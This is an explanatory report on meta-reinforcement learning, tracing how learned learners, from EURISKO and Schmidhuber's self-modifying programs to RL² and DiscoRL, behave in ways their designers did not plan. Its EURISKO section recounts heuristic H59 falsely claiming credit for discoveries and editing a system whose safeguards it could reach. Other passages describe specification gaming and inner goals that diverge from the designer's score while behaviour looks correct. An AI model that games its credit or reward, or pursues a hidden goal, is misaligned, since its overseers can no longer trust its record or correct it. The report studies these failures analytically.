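# Meta-learning in reinforcement learning and the unexpected behaviour of the learners it produces

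## Reinforcement learning, meta-learning and what counts as unexpected

Meta-learning is the use of one learning process to produce or improve another. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this usually means a slow process that shapes a fast one. The slow process runs across many tasks, and the fast one learns each new task. Engineers want this because ordinary reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of practice, and a learner already trained to learn efficiently needs less. They specify the goal of the slow process but not how the fast one should work. Fast learners have occasionally done things the engineers had not planned, from the self-modifying programs of the 1990s to the language-model agents of 2026.

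### States, rewards and the discount factor

At each step, a reinforcement learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, a function $\pi(a|s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

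Most tasks come in episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment normally resets. Within an episode the agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The reward at step $t$ itself counts in full, the next one counts $\gamma$ times its size, the one after that $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Murphy also gives a second way to read the number: the agent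 behaves as if each step had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that comes to about 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

If $\gamma$ is zero, every term after the first vanishes and the agent is, in Murphy's words, "completely myopic", meaning that only the immediate reward matters to it. Suppose a kitchen robot earns a point for a finished meal and loses a little for each movement. With a discount factor of zero, it will stand in the doorway forever, because each step towards the stove loses reward now and the point for the meal comes only later. This short-sightedness can be useful to a designer who does not want a learner to steer events for the sake of later reward.

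The sum also ends with the episode, so under this formula the agent earns nothing for making the next episode easier. Several of the later surprises come from training methods that removed that limit, on purpose or by accident.

### Two loops

A reinforcement learning algorithm is itself a function. Data about a task goes in (the states, actions and rewards so far) and a policy comes out. People have traditionally designed that function by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) define it in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a machine learns part or all of it. In symbols,

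$$\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data from the current task, $\phi$ stands for whatever adapts to that task, and $\theta$ for the meta-parameters, which stay the same while the agent works on it. Running $f_\theta$ on a task is the inner loop. Changing $\theta$ is the job of the outer loop.

Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef. Home kitchens have different layouts, and pots and spices may be stored out of sight. Training the robot from scratch in a customer's kitchen would take too long and could be dangerous, since an untrained robot's movements are close to random.

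One pass of the inner loop might go as follows. The robot enters a kitchen it has never seen and tries to cook a dinner, which is one episode. It opens a cupboard and finds plates, then opens another and finds the pot. The record of what it did and saw grows, and the inner loop turns that record into changed behaviour, so that the robot goes straight to the right cupboard the next time it needs the pot. When the dinner is over the kitchen returns to a starting state and a new attempt begins, but the robot keeps what it has found out. A sequence of episodes on the same task, with this knowledge carried across, is a trial. (Some researchers say "lifetime" instead.)

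One pass of the outer loop takes in many such trials:

- The engineers draw a batch of kitchens from the task distribution, the set of possible training kitchens together with their probabilities.
- The robot runs a trial in each kitchen with $\theta$ held fixed.
- A score, the meta-objective, measures how well the trials went. It is often the total reward over all the episodes of a trial.
- The outer loop shifts $\theta$ in a direction that should raise the score. The robot then loses everything it knew about those particular kitchens, and a fresh batch comes up.

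After enough passes, $\theta$ holds a way of learning about a new kitchen, such as looking near the stove first, and little that is specific to any one kitchen. Trials can last a few episodes, as here, or hundreds or more. When they are that long, the inner loop looks much like an ordinary training run.

Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks. Meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training, since it has to produce a whole learning procedure, and that procedure fits the tasks it was trained on and may do badly on others. They also observe that human effort shifts from designing the algorithm to designing the training environments. This shift matters a great deal for unexpected behaviour, because engineers can no longer find the learning procedure by reading their own code. They know the task distribution and the meta-objective, but training produces whatever inner loop scores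 well on them.

### What the outer loop can set

An outer loop can set the weights of a network with memory. In RL², which two research groups proposed independently in 2016, the inner loop is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step. The network receives the current state of the environment and its own last action and reward. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task only through its internal state, which carries over between episodes. Researchers call this kind of change, driven by stored history or network activity, in-context adaptation.

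Meta-learning can also set a starting point for gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that most increases the return. The standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Its inner loop takes an ordinary step, $\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla \hat{J}(\phi_0)$, where $\hat{J}$ is the estimated return on the current task and $\alpha$ is the step size. Its outer loop adjusts the starting weights $\phi_0$ so that the policy does well *after* the step. The robot may therefore cook badly on its first evening, as long as it cooks well after that evening's practice.

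A third option is to set the rule for updating the weights from experience, or the reward the inner loop learns from. This inner reward can differ from the one the engineers care about. For example, the outer loop may add a reward for opening unfamiliar cupboards if that makes the learner do better in the end.

Finally, an outer loop can manage the settings of a population of learners, such as the size of their learning steps or the weight each gives to different rewards. In population-based training, many learners run in parallel, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. This process selects whole learners by their performance over some stretch of training, even if each learner's own algorithm optimizes only for the next reward.

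These choices lead to different behaviour away from the training tasks. Because MAML's inner loop is still a general-purpose algorithm, it can under certain conditions keep improving on a task unlike any in its training, as Beck and colleagues note. The RL² network is trained towards the best possible behaviour, within its task distribution, for an agent that does not yet know which task it faces. Outside that distribution it may generalise poorly. A designer who expects it to keep learning in an unfamiliar environment is relying on an ability that the training never tested.

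### Learned update rules

For most of the field's history, people worked out update rules by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) replaced the handmade rule with a neural network. Their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) uses inputs such as the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and some predictions by the agent to determine how the agent should change. They meta-trained it only on toy environments, but it still achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games.

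Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, a much larger effort in the same direction, in *disco rl*, a project page from Google DeepMind. A meta-network defines the loss, the quantity that each agent reduces as it learns. This network starts out random, so the agents at first learn by a random rule. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, shares the meta-network. The system uses their performance to compute a meta-gradient, the direction in which to adjust the meta-network so that agents who learn by it will do better. One version, Disco57, was trained on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, was trained on more varied environments. The team tested both on games from neither training set, including NetHack and Sokoban, and claims that DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. These are the laboratory's own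 results, though it has released the code and the Disco103 rule for others to check.

There are other ways to find such rules, but until recently hardly anyone had compared them. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They studied several replaceable parts of a training run: the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes; the penalty that keeps a new policy close to the old one; and the whole policy update, as in LPG. For each part they tried some or all of four methods. First, they trained a black-box network, either by meta-gradients or by evolution strategies, which try many random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that did best. Second, they distilled this network by training another of the same or smaller size to imitate it. Third, they tried to distil it into a readable formula. Fourth,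 they asked a language model to propose new rules as code, starting from a known one.

No method was best in every case. For the policy penalty, the language model's proposals did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to the proposals staying close to their starting point, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used hand-made algorithm. With OPEN, an optimiser that takes many more inputs, both the language model and the readable formulas failed badly in the simpler version without memory. In the version with memory, the language model's best proposal was very close to Adam, a standard optimiser, and transferred better than the black-box network, which had overfitted. The black-box networks could use the most information, but nobody could read them, so any oddity in such a rule has to be found by observing behaviour. Meta-training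 took so much compute that each rule was learned in only one run. The language model was o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the findings about language models in particular may not last.

All of this work tests rules only on agents that learn alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines what happens when Disco103, or an agent trained with OPEN, has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning. The environment then changes in response to the learner, which did not happen when these rules were trained.

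### Many tasks, one policy

Meta-learning, like multi-task learning, trains one policy on a distribution of tasks. In multi-task reinforcement learning, as Beck and colleagues define it, the agent also receives a true description of the task it faces. A multi-task kitchen robot, for example, gets the floor plan and has no need to search. Without a plan, a meta-learning robot has to work out from its own experience which kitchen it is in. It therefore needs a way to carry information forward, and it needs to explore, because its actions determine what data it can learn from.

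A full description of the task makes the problem easier, but it may not help the robot with a new task. If the description is only a label, such as "kitchen 14", a multi-task robot can do nothing sensible in a kitchen 15 that it never saw in training. A robot that has learned to look around may manage. Ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning also differ from meta-learning, because an engineer who trains the robot in one kitchen and then retrains it in the customer's has not designed the first stage to make the second easier.

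Meta-learning can therefore arise without anyone intending it. If a policy has a memory, is not given the description, and is trained with reward across many tasks, the setup is very close to RL², whatever its designers call it.

### What makes a case unexpected

A learner's behaviour is unexpected only if it differs from what someone expected, and in published work researchers rarely state their expectations in advance. This report counts a case as unexpected if any one of three signs is present.

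The authors may report surprise, as Oh, Hessel and colleagues did when they used the word "surprisingly" to describe LPG's transfer from toy environments to Atari. This sign is the easiest to find and probably the weakest, because authors have reasons to present a result as surprising, and surprisingly good performance differs from a learner doing something unwanted.

Behaviour can be unexpected in the sense that it contradicts a stated design assumption. A designer may assume, for example, that a learner which maximises only immediate reward will never give any up for later gain, or that a network whose weights no longer change has stopped learning. If the learner does give up immediate reward for later gain, or the network keeps learning, the assumption was false whether or not anyone was surprised.

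Behaviour can also be unexpected in that someone inspects a trained learner and finds it doing something nobody trained it to do. The DiscoRL agents are a mild, borderline example. Their designers had them make extra predictions without specifying what these should be about, and later found that the predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future choices would be. The designers had left this open on purpose, so they expected the predictions to carry some information but didn't know in advance what it would be.

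In quite a few cases, researchers suspected that a certain kind of training would produce a certain behaviour and built an experiment to find out, so the result surprised nobody. This report still includes such a case if the behaviour breaks an assumption on which designs of that kind rest. An environment built to bring out a behaviour can show that the behaviour is possible and what causes it, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would appear in a system built for another purpose. A behaviour that researchers found by accident is better evidence of that, though its cause is usually less clear.

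Ordinary reward exploitation does not count as unexpected behaviour here. Suppose the kitchen robot earns reward when its camera sees no dirty dishes, and it learns to push them behind the toaster. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well by the stated measure without doing what the designers intended, and a single learner with one badly chosen reward can produce it. It would count if a second level of learning contributed. For example, the training kitchens might have differed in where the camera could see, and the robot might have learned from them to spend its first evening in any new kitchen finding the blind spots. The outer loop would then have produced a way of learning to exploit the reward that works even in kitchens the engineers never saw.

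## Before 2016: self-modifying programs and evolved learners

Long before meta-reinforcement learning was named, a few researchers built programs in which one process changed how another learned. Some programs evaluated these changes by a worth score, others by reward over a whole lifetime, and others by survival. In each case, the inner learner could end up with rules or goals that nobody would have written for it.

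### EURISKO and the heuristic that claimed credit

Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO at Stanford University in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting mathematical concepts. AM eventually failed, apparently because it could not find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat therefore made EURISKO search on two levels, for good designs or conjectures and for better heuristics for finding them.

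The program described in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots, and scored it from 0 to 1000 in a slot called Worth. In a space-battle game, the unit for the energy gun started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that thick enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns. A separate slot, MyWorth, recorded how useful the unit had been to the program's own research, based on factors such as wasted computing time and fruitful analogies.

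Heuristics were also units. If several suited a task, a higher Worth was one reason to choose one over another. Heuristics could also operate on each other, so one might create a more general version of another that had a good record.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't see why it was rated so highly. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard written into it. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

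Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, on the website Alignment Forum, retell the story slightly differently. They describe a heuristic that named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, whereas Lenat wrote of conjectures. The mix-up may come from another slot, MyCreator, which recorded the person or heuristic that had made a unit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how these slots gradually filled with the names of heuristics, which was ordinary record-keeping.

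H59 exploited a system of credit assignment, which works out which parts of a program deserve credit for a result. This was not reinforcement learning in today's sense, because EURISKO did not train a policy to maximise a return, and hand-written rules did much of the raising and lowering of Worth. After about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat also went through the results himself, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he understood and liked.

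Still, H59 is a good example of what can go wrong with two levels of learning. A rule could succeed either by contributing to good conjectures or by changing the record of which rules had contributed, and the second way was easier. Nobody had designed EURISKO to demonstrate this problem, and because H59 was a readable rule, the program's builders could see exactly how it worked. But the evidence is one short account by EURISKO's author, which doesn't indicate how often such rules arose. He does call the problem "generic", which suggests that H59 was not an isolated case. He also reports that one of the first heuristics EURISKO eliminated was a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible.

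EURISKO is better known for winning the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured and full of small missile weapons. Many of its designs relied on quirks in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit.

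Taken alone, the crew trick is ordinary specification gaming, and Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, welcomed it. But EURISKO had also learned a general heuristic from its simulated battles, to choose designs that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. The organisers changed the rules to close the 1981 loopholes, but the program could still use this heuristic to find new ones. It quickly led the program to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the winning fleet of 1982. EURISKO did not do all this unaided. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%.

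### Reward over a whole life

Lenat hoped that EURISKO would also improve its own control code, the part that decided what to work on next, but its attempts always produced bugs. A program that can rewrite itself needs a way to discard bad changes, and recent agents that rewrite their own code have the same need.

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on meta-learning in the 1990s with self-modifying policies. Such a policy chooses among instructions, some of which act on the environment while others change the policy itself. The changed policy then chooses the next changes. The same instructions are used for learning, learning to learn and any higher levels, so there is no fixed boundary between them.

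Schmidhuber also stopped measuring success by episode. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, the system acts in one unbroken sequence, and its goal is to maximise the reward it collects over its entire life. An action that brings no reward now can therefore be worthwhile if it changes the environment so that more reward is available later, however much later that is. Time spent learning counts too, so a slow improvement to the learning procedure has to bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it took.

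To decide which changes to keep, he used the success-story algorithm, which he describes in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*. The learner records each self-modification on a stack, together with what it needs to undo it. At certain moments it checks whether reward has come in faster since each surviving modification than it did over the longer stretch since the one before. Write $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_k$ for the times of the surviving modifications. They may stay if

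$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

If the chain of inequalities fails, the algorithm undoes the latest modification and checks again.

Suppose a learner changes itself at step 500, when it has earned 50 points, and again at step 800, when it has 100. By step 1,000 it has 130 points, a lifetime average of 0.13 per step. Since the first change it has earned 80 points in 500 steps, or 0.16 per step. This is above the lifetime average, so the algorithm keeps the first change. Since the second change it has earned 30 points in 200 steps, or 0.15 per step. This is above the lifetime average but below the rate since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second change.

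The method keeps a modification if reward speeds up afterwards, whatever the modification was meant to do and even if it looks senseless to a programmer. This makes the method general, but the test does not establish that the modification caused the improvement. If reward speeds up for some other reason, a useless modification made just beforehand can pass. The learner keeps checking for the rest of its life, so it may undo the modification later, but a long run of good luck can keep a bad change in place.

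### Inherited goals and shielding

Biological evolution is the obvious model for an outer loop. It shapes what an animal is born able to do and what it finds pleasant or painful, and the animal learns the rest itself. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992).

Each organism in Ackley and Littman's artificial ecosystem inherited two neural networks. An action network chose what to do, and an evaluation network judged how good the organism's situation was. During the organism's life, reinforcement learning trained the action network on those judgements. The evaluation network worked as a set of inherited goals, which only evolution could improve. Birth and death rates followed from the organisms' behaviour rather than being set by hand, so evolution, the outer loop, had no formula for a good organism. Organisms that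 survived and reproduced passed on their networks.

Ackley and Littman compared populations and found support for the idea that evolution and learning can help each other. They then examined the history of one successful population in detail to find out why it lasted so long and why it eventually died out.

Part of its success came from the Baldwin effect, in which learning steers evolution. An organism whose instincts are slightly wrong can survive by learning the right behaviour. Offspring that happen to be born closer to that behaviour have an advantage because they need to learn less. Over many generations, behaviour that their ancestors had to learn can become inborn.

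Its extinction involved what Ackley and Littman call shielding, in which good inherited actions keep a harmful inherited evaluation from doing enough damage for selection to remove it. For example, an organism born with a strong tendency to run from predators is rarely near one, so it hardly matters how its evaluation network rates being near one. If a mutation makes that rating favourable, the organism still runs away and has as many offspring as its neighbours, so the mutation can spread by chance. But when a descendant runs away a little less reliably, reinforcement learning will train it to approach predators.

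Before that point, an observer who looked only at behaviour would have found nothing wrong with such organisms. They behaved as a designer would have wanted, even though the designer would have rejected their goal. The account covers only one population in a simulated world, so it provides little evidence of how common shielding is. It does show that a learner can succeed under the outer loop without having a good inner goal.

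### Why a different reward can serve better

Shielding lets a bad goal survive because the goal rarely affects the result, but a goal that differs from the outer score can also survive because it improves the result. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) sets out a framework for this second case.

They separated two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A fitness function, the counterpart of an animal's reproductive success, scores the agent's whole history. A reward function is what the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

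$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

Here $h_r$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$, $F$ is the fitness function, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The fitness function may itself be one of the candidate rewards, but the formula scores it like any other.

Fitness would be the best possible reward for an agent that could work out the best behaviour from it alone. Real learners have limited time and see only part of what is going on, so other rewards can serve them better. An animal has offspring too few times to learn by trial and error what leads to them, but it eats thousands of times. If it finds sweet food pleasant, it gets frequent lessons in finding energy, and it will probably leave more descendants than an animal that takes satisfaction only in having descendants. However, it will go on liking sweetness even where sugar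 harms it.

Singh and colleagues found that even simple problems had many reward functions that led to better results than the obvious one for the task. They searched exhaustively, which limited them to simple rewards such as a preference for certain objects.

The formula also accounts for much of what happened in the older systems. An outer loop compares results, so it keeps an inner goal that resembles the outer score only if that goal leads to the best results. A designer can't conclude from the outer score alone that the learner is pursuing it. That assumption is often harmless, but it needs checking.

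### Rewards learned for a lifetime of episodes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradients, and so could look for much richer rewards. They call the designer's reward extrinsic and the learned one intrinsic. Their agents live through a "lifetime" of many episodes, which is a trial in the terms used here. The outer loop could score a reward function by the ordinary return of a single episode, $G^{\text{ep}}$, or by the lifetime return,

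$$G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

where $r$ is the extrinsic reward and $T$ is the number of steps in the whole lifetime.

At the start of each lifetime, an agent with a random policy gets a new task. It learns by an ordinary policy-gradient method and tries to maximise only the intrinsic reward within the current episode. A recurrent network computes that reward from everything that has happened so far in the lifetime. The outer loop adjusts this network by meta-gradients, as in DiscoRL, to increase $G^{\text{life}}$. Tracking the effect of an adjustment through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues stopped the calculation after a few updates and trained another network to estimate the extrinsic reward still to come. Only the reward function passes to the next lifetime.

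They tested the method in small grid worlds, chosen so that they could tell what the learned reward encoded. In one, the agent looked for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back there. Hand-designed curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

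Another world had three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed between lifetimes but not within one. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. To maximise reward in a single episode, an agent should take C, which is worth 0.25 on average, rather than A, which averages zero. Over a lifetime, it should also try A. Trying A once gives up an average of 0.25, but an agent that knows the values of both A and C can take the better one from then on, for an average of about 0.40 per episode. On average, the extra reward makes up for that loss within two more episodes. The learned reward led agents to A and C in the first episodes, then to whichever had proved better, and it penalised visits to B throughout.

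In a third environment, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key itself had no value. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy.

The oddest result came from a world in which objects A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for agents that collected the better object, although doing so still earned the most extrinsic reward. The agents then behaved more randomly and adapted faster once the values changed. The penalty therefore raised their total extrinsic reward over the lifetime, though it would look like a fault to anyone who saw only those few episodes.

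Zheng and colleagues had expected some of this. They had predicted that agents would learn to seek information wherever it was useful, and they designed the worlds to test that. Yet the agents gave up extrinsic reward in one episode for the sake of later ones, which episodic learners would seem to have no reason to do. Each agent maximised reward within a single episode and could not itself carry information about the objects from one episode to the next. The agents behaved this way because the reward network retained information from earlier episodes and the outer loop had trained that network on the whole lifetime.

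Zheng and colleagues checked both parts of this explanation. When they gave the reward network only the current time-step, performance fell badly. When they kept its memory but trained it on $G^{\text{ep}}$, it did worse in the worlds with objects or boxes to compare. An episode spent trying A may end in a loss, and the episodic score counts that loss against the reward function that encouraged the attempt, regardless of what the agent learned.

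Zheng and colleagues found that the learned rewards could also train agents unlike those they had been developed with, including agents with reversed controls, agents with added diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. Policies from RL² and MAML performed poorly with reversed controls because what they had learned was tied to particular movements. On the original tasks, however, RL² did better than the learned reward because its network could already navigate at the start of a new lifetime, while an agent with a learned reward had to start with random movements.

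## 2016 to 2018: reward over several episodes becomes the objective

In RL² (2016) and MAML (2017), which Zheng and colleagues used for comparison, a learner's score depends on its reward over several episodes of the same task, or at the end of them, so an episode that goes badly can still raise the score. Whether it does depends on how the engineers add up the rewards, and a small change to that sum can make a different behaviour the best one.

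### Three ways to score a trial

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected return of a single episode. If $r^{(n)}_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of the $n$th episode, that episode's return is

$$G^{(n)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r^{(n)}_t$$

and the ordinary objective is $\mathbb{E}[G^{(1)}]$. A trial has $N$ episodes, and engineers can score it in at least three ways:

$$J_{\text{sum}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} G^{(n)}\Big],\qquad J_{\text{disc}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\beta^{\,n-1}G^{(n)}\Big],\qquad J_{\text{last}}=\mathbb{E}\big[G^{(N)}\big]$$

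$J_{\text{sum}}$ counts every episode in full. $J_{\text{disc}}$ gives each episode $\beta$ times the weight of the one before, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. $J_{\text{last}}$ counts only the final episode. The averages cover both the tasks in the task distribution and chance events within a task.

Beck and colleagues use a more general objective that counts reward only after the first $K$ of $N$ episodes. With $K=0$ it is the sum over all episodes, $J_{\text{sum}}$, and with $K=N-1$ it is the reward from the last episode alone, $J_{\text{last}}$. They point out that a learner can take more risks in episodes that don't count. A customer who has to eat every dinner a robot chef cooks would want $J_{\text{sum}}$, while an engineer who can spend a weekend setting the robot up and throw away the failed dinners would want $J_{\text{last}}$.

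Engineers often apply the discount at every step and carry it across episode boundaries. If each episode lasts $T$ steps, a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step amounts to $\beta=\gamma^T$ per episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 0.90 for episodes of 10 steps but only 0.08 for episodes of 250 steps. An engineer who picks 0.99 because it is familiar may therefore unintentionally give later episodes very little weight.

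### A known option and an unknown one

Suppose a learner chooses one of two options in each episode. The known option always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown option always gives 1 in 40% of tasks and always gives 0 in the other 60%. The learner has learned these odds from earlier tasks, and it remembers earlier episodes in the same trial. One try of the unknown option shows which reward it gives in the current task. If the reward is 1, the learner keeps choosing that option; otherwise, it returns to the known one.

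In a trial of three episodes, a learner that tries the unknown option first earns 3 in the good case and $0+0.6+0.6=1.2$ in the bad one. The average is $0.4\times 3+0.6\times 1.2=1.92$. Keeping to the known option earns 1.80. Other ways of scoring give other answers:

| Score | Unknown option first | Known option throughout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode | 0.40 | 0.60 | Known |
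| Sum of two episodes | 1.16 | 1.20 | Known |
| Sum of three episodes | 1.92 | 1.80 | Unknown |
| Three episodes, $\beta=0.6$ | 1.13 | 1.18 | Known |
| Last of two episodes only | 0.76 | 0.60 | Unknown |

Trying the unknown option lowers the average reward in the first episode by 0.20, but raises it in every later episode from 0.60 to 0.76, a gain of 0.16. It takes two later episodes to make up for the loss. With a discount of 0.6 per episode, the gains from those two episodes shrink to about 0.15 in total, and the trial would need five episodes for trying the option to be worthwhile. If only the last episode counts, the loss in the first doesn't matter, so any gain makes trying the option worthwhile.

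The options and the learner's memory are the same in every row. Someone who watched only the first episode of the three-episode learner would see it take an option worth 0.4 on average when one worth 0.6 was available, and would probably think the learner was faulty. Memory also matters, because a learner that forgot everything between episodes would gain nothing from trying that option, however the engineers scored the trial.

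### Uncertainty as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process generalises this reasoning. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. A learner that doesn't know which task it faces can't plan with that description, because the same action in the same state may lead to different results in different tasks. The Bayes-adaptive version therefore replaces the state with a hyper-state $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the learner's belief, a probability for each task it might be facing. After every step the learner updates $b$ by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the tasks that made the latest observation likely.

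Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), studied procedures for solving such processes, and later researchers often cite it for this formulation. The idea is older. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites work by Martin from 1967 as well as Duff's, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960. Feldbaum called the theory "dual" because the controller steers both the state and its own estimate of the state.

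In the example with two options the ordinary state never changes, so the belief is all there is. Let $b$ be the probability that the unknown option is good, and $V_n(b)$ the most a learner can expect to earn with $n$ episodes left. Then

$$V_n(b)=\max\big\{\,0.6+V_{n-1}(b),\;\; b\,[1+V_{n-1}(1)]+(1-b)\,V_{n-1}(0)\,\big\}$$

The left-hand term is the value of taking the known option, which leaves the belief unchanged. The right-hand term is the value of trying the other option, which moves the belief to 1 or 0. Each remaining episode is then worth 1 if the belief is 1, or 0.6 if it is 0. Starting from $V_0=0$ and $b=0.4$, the formula gives $V_1=0.6$, $V_2=1.2$ and $V_3=1.92$, each equal to the larger of the corresponding sums in the table.

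The formula contains no bonus for curiosity, so information is valuable only because it takes the learner to a hyper-state from which it can earn more reward. As *VariBAD* (2019) states, the optimal learner therefore explores only as far as this raises its expected return within the horizon, the period over which reward is counted. It tries the unknown option with three episodes left, but not with two.

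Researchers call this behaviour Bayes-optimal, meaning the best possible for a learner that doesn't know its task. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) observes that it tends to earn less than the best policy for a learner that does. A learner told in advance which kind of task it faced would earn $3\times 0.76=2.28$ over three episodes. The uninformed learner earns 0.36 less, because in 60% of tasks it gives up 0.6 in one episode to find out which kind it faces. A perfect learner would therefore do some things that look wasteful, and a designer has to know the horizon and the task distribution to tell them from mistakes.

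Exact solutions are rarely possible, and Duff and Barto call the general problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. The number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner plans ahead (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). If every step offers two actions and each can have two results, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

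Meta-learning avoids the calculation and only requires that engineers can sample tasks from the distribution. They train a network to score highly over whole trials, and if training goes well, its behaviour approaches the Bayes-optimal one without anyone having written down a belief. VariBAD follows the theory more closely by training one part of the system to estimate the belief and another to act on it.

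### How RL² trains a network to adapt

Duan and colleagues started from a comparison with people. Learning an Atari game took a reinforcement learner nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player needed about two hours. They put this down largely to the lack of a good prior, meaning knowledge about what tasks are usually like, and set out to train that knowledge into a network. A trial runs as follows:

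1. The system draws a task from the distribution and clears the network's memory.
2. At every step, besides the current state and its own last action and reward, the network receives a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended. At the very first step, when there is no last action or reward, it gets placeholder values.
3. The network combines these inputs with its memory, a list of 256 numbers, and produces an updated memory and a probability for each action. It is a gated recurrent unit, a common design that learns what to keep in memory and what to overwrite.
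4. When an episode ends the memory stays, and the flag is the network's sign that a new attempt has begun. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the memory after each episode, which brought no improvement.
5. After the last episode the trial ends and the memory is lost. Once it has a batch of trials, the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the weights so as to increase the discounted reward of a whole trial.

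To score well across the distribution, the network has to identify and remember which task it faces. It is not told to explore, but counting reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore the task as fast as possible so that the later episodes go well, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The simplest test was the multi-armed bandit. Each of 5, 10 or 50 arms gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the learner doesn't know, and an episode is a single pull. Excellent hand-designed methods exist for this problem, including the Gittins index, which gives the Bayes-optimal choice when pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² had an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² did worse than the Gittins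 index, averaging 438.9 against 463.7.

Duan and colleagues tested whether the network or its training caused that gap. They trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

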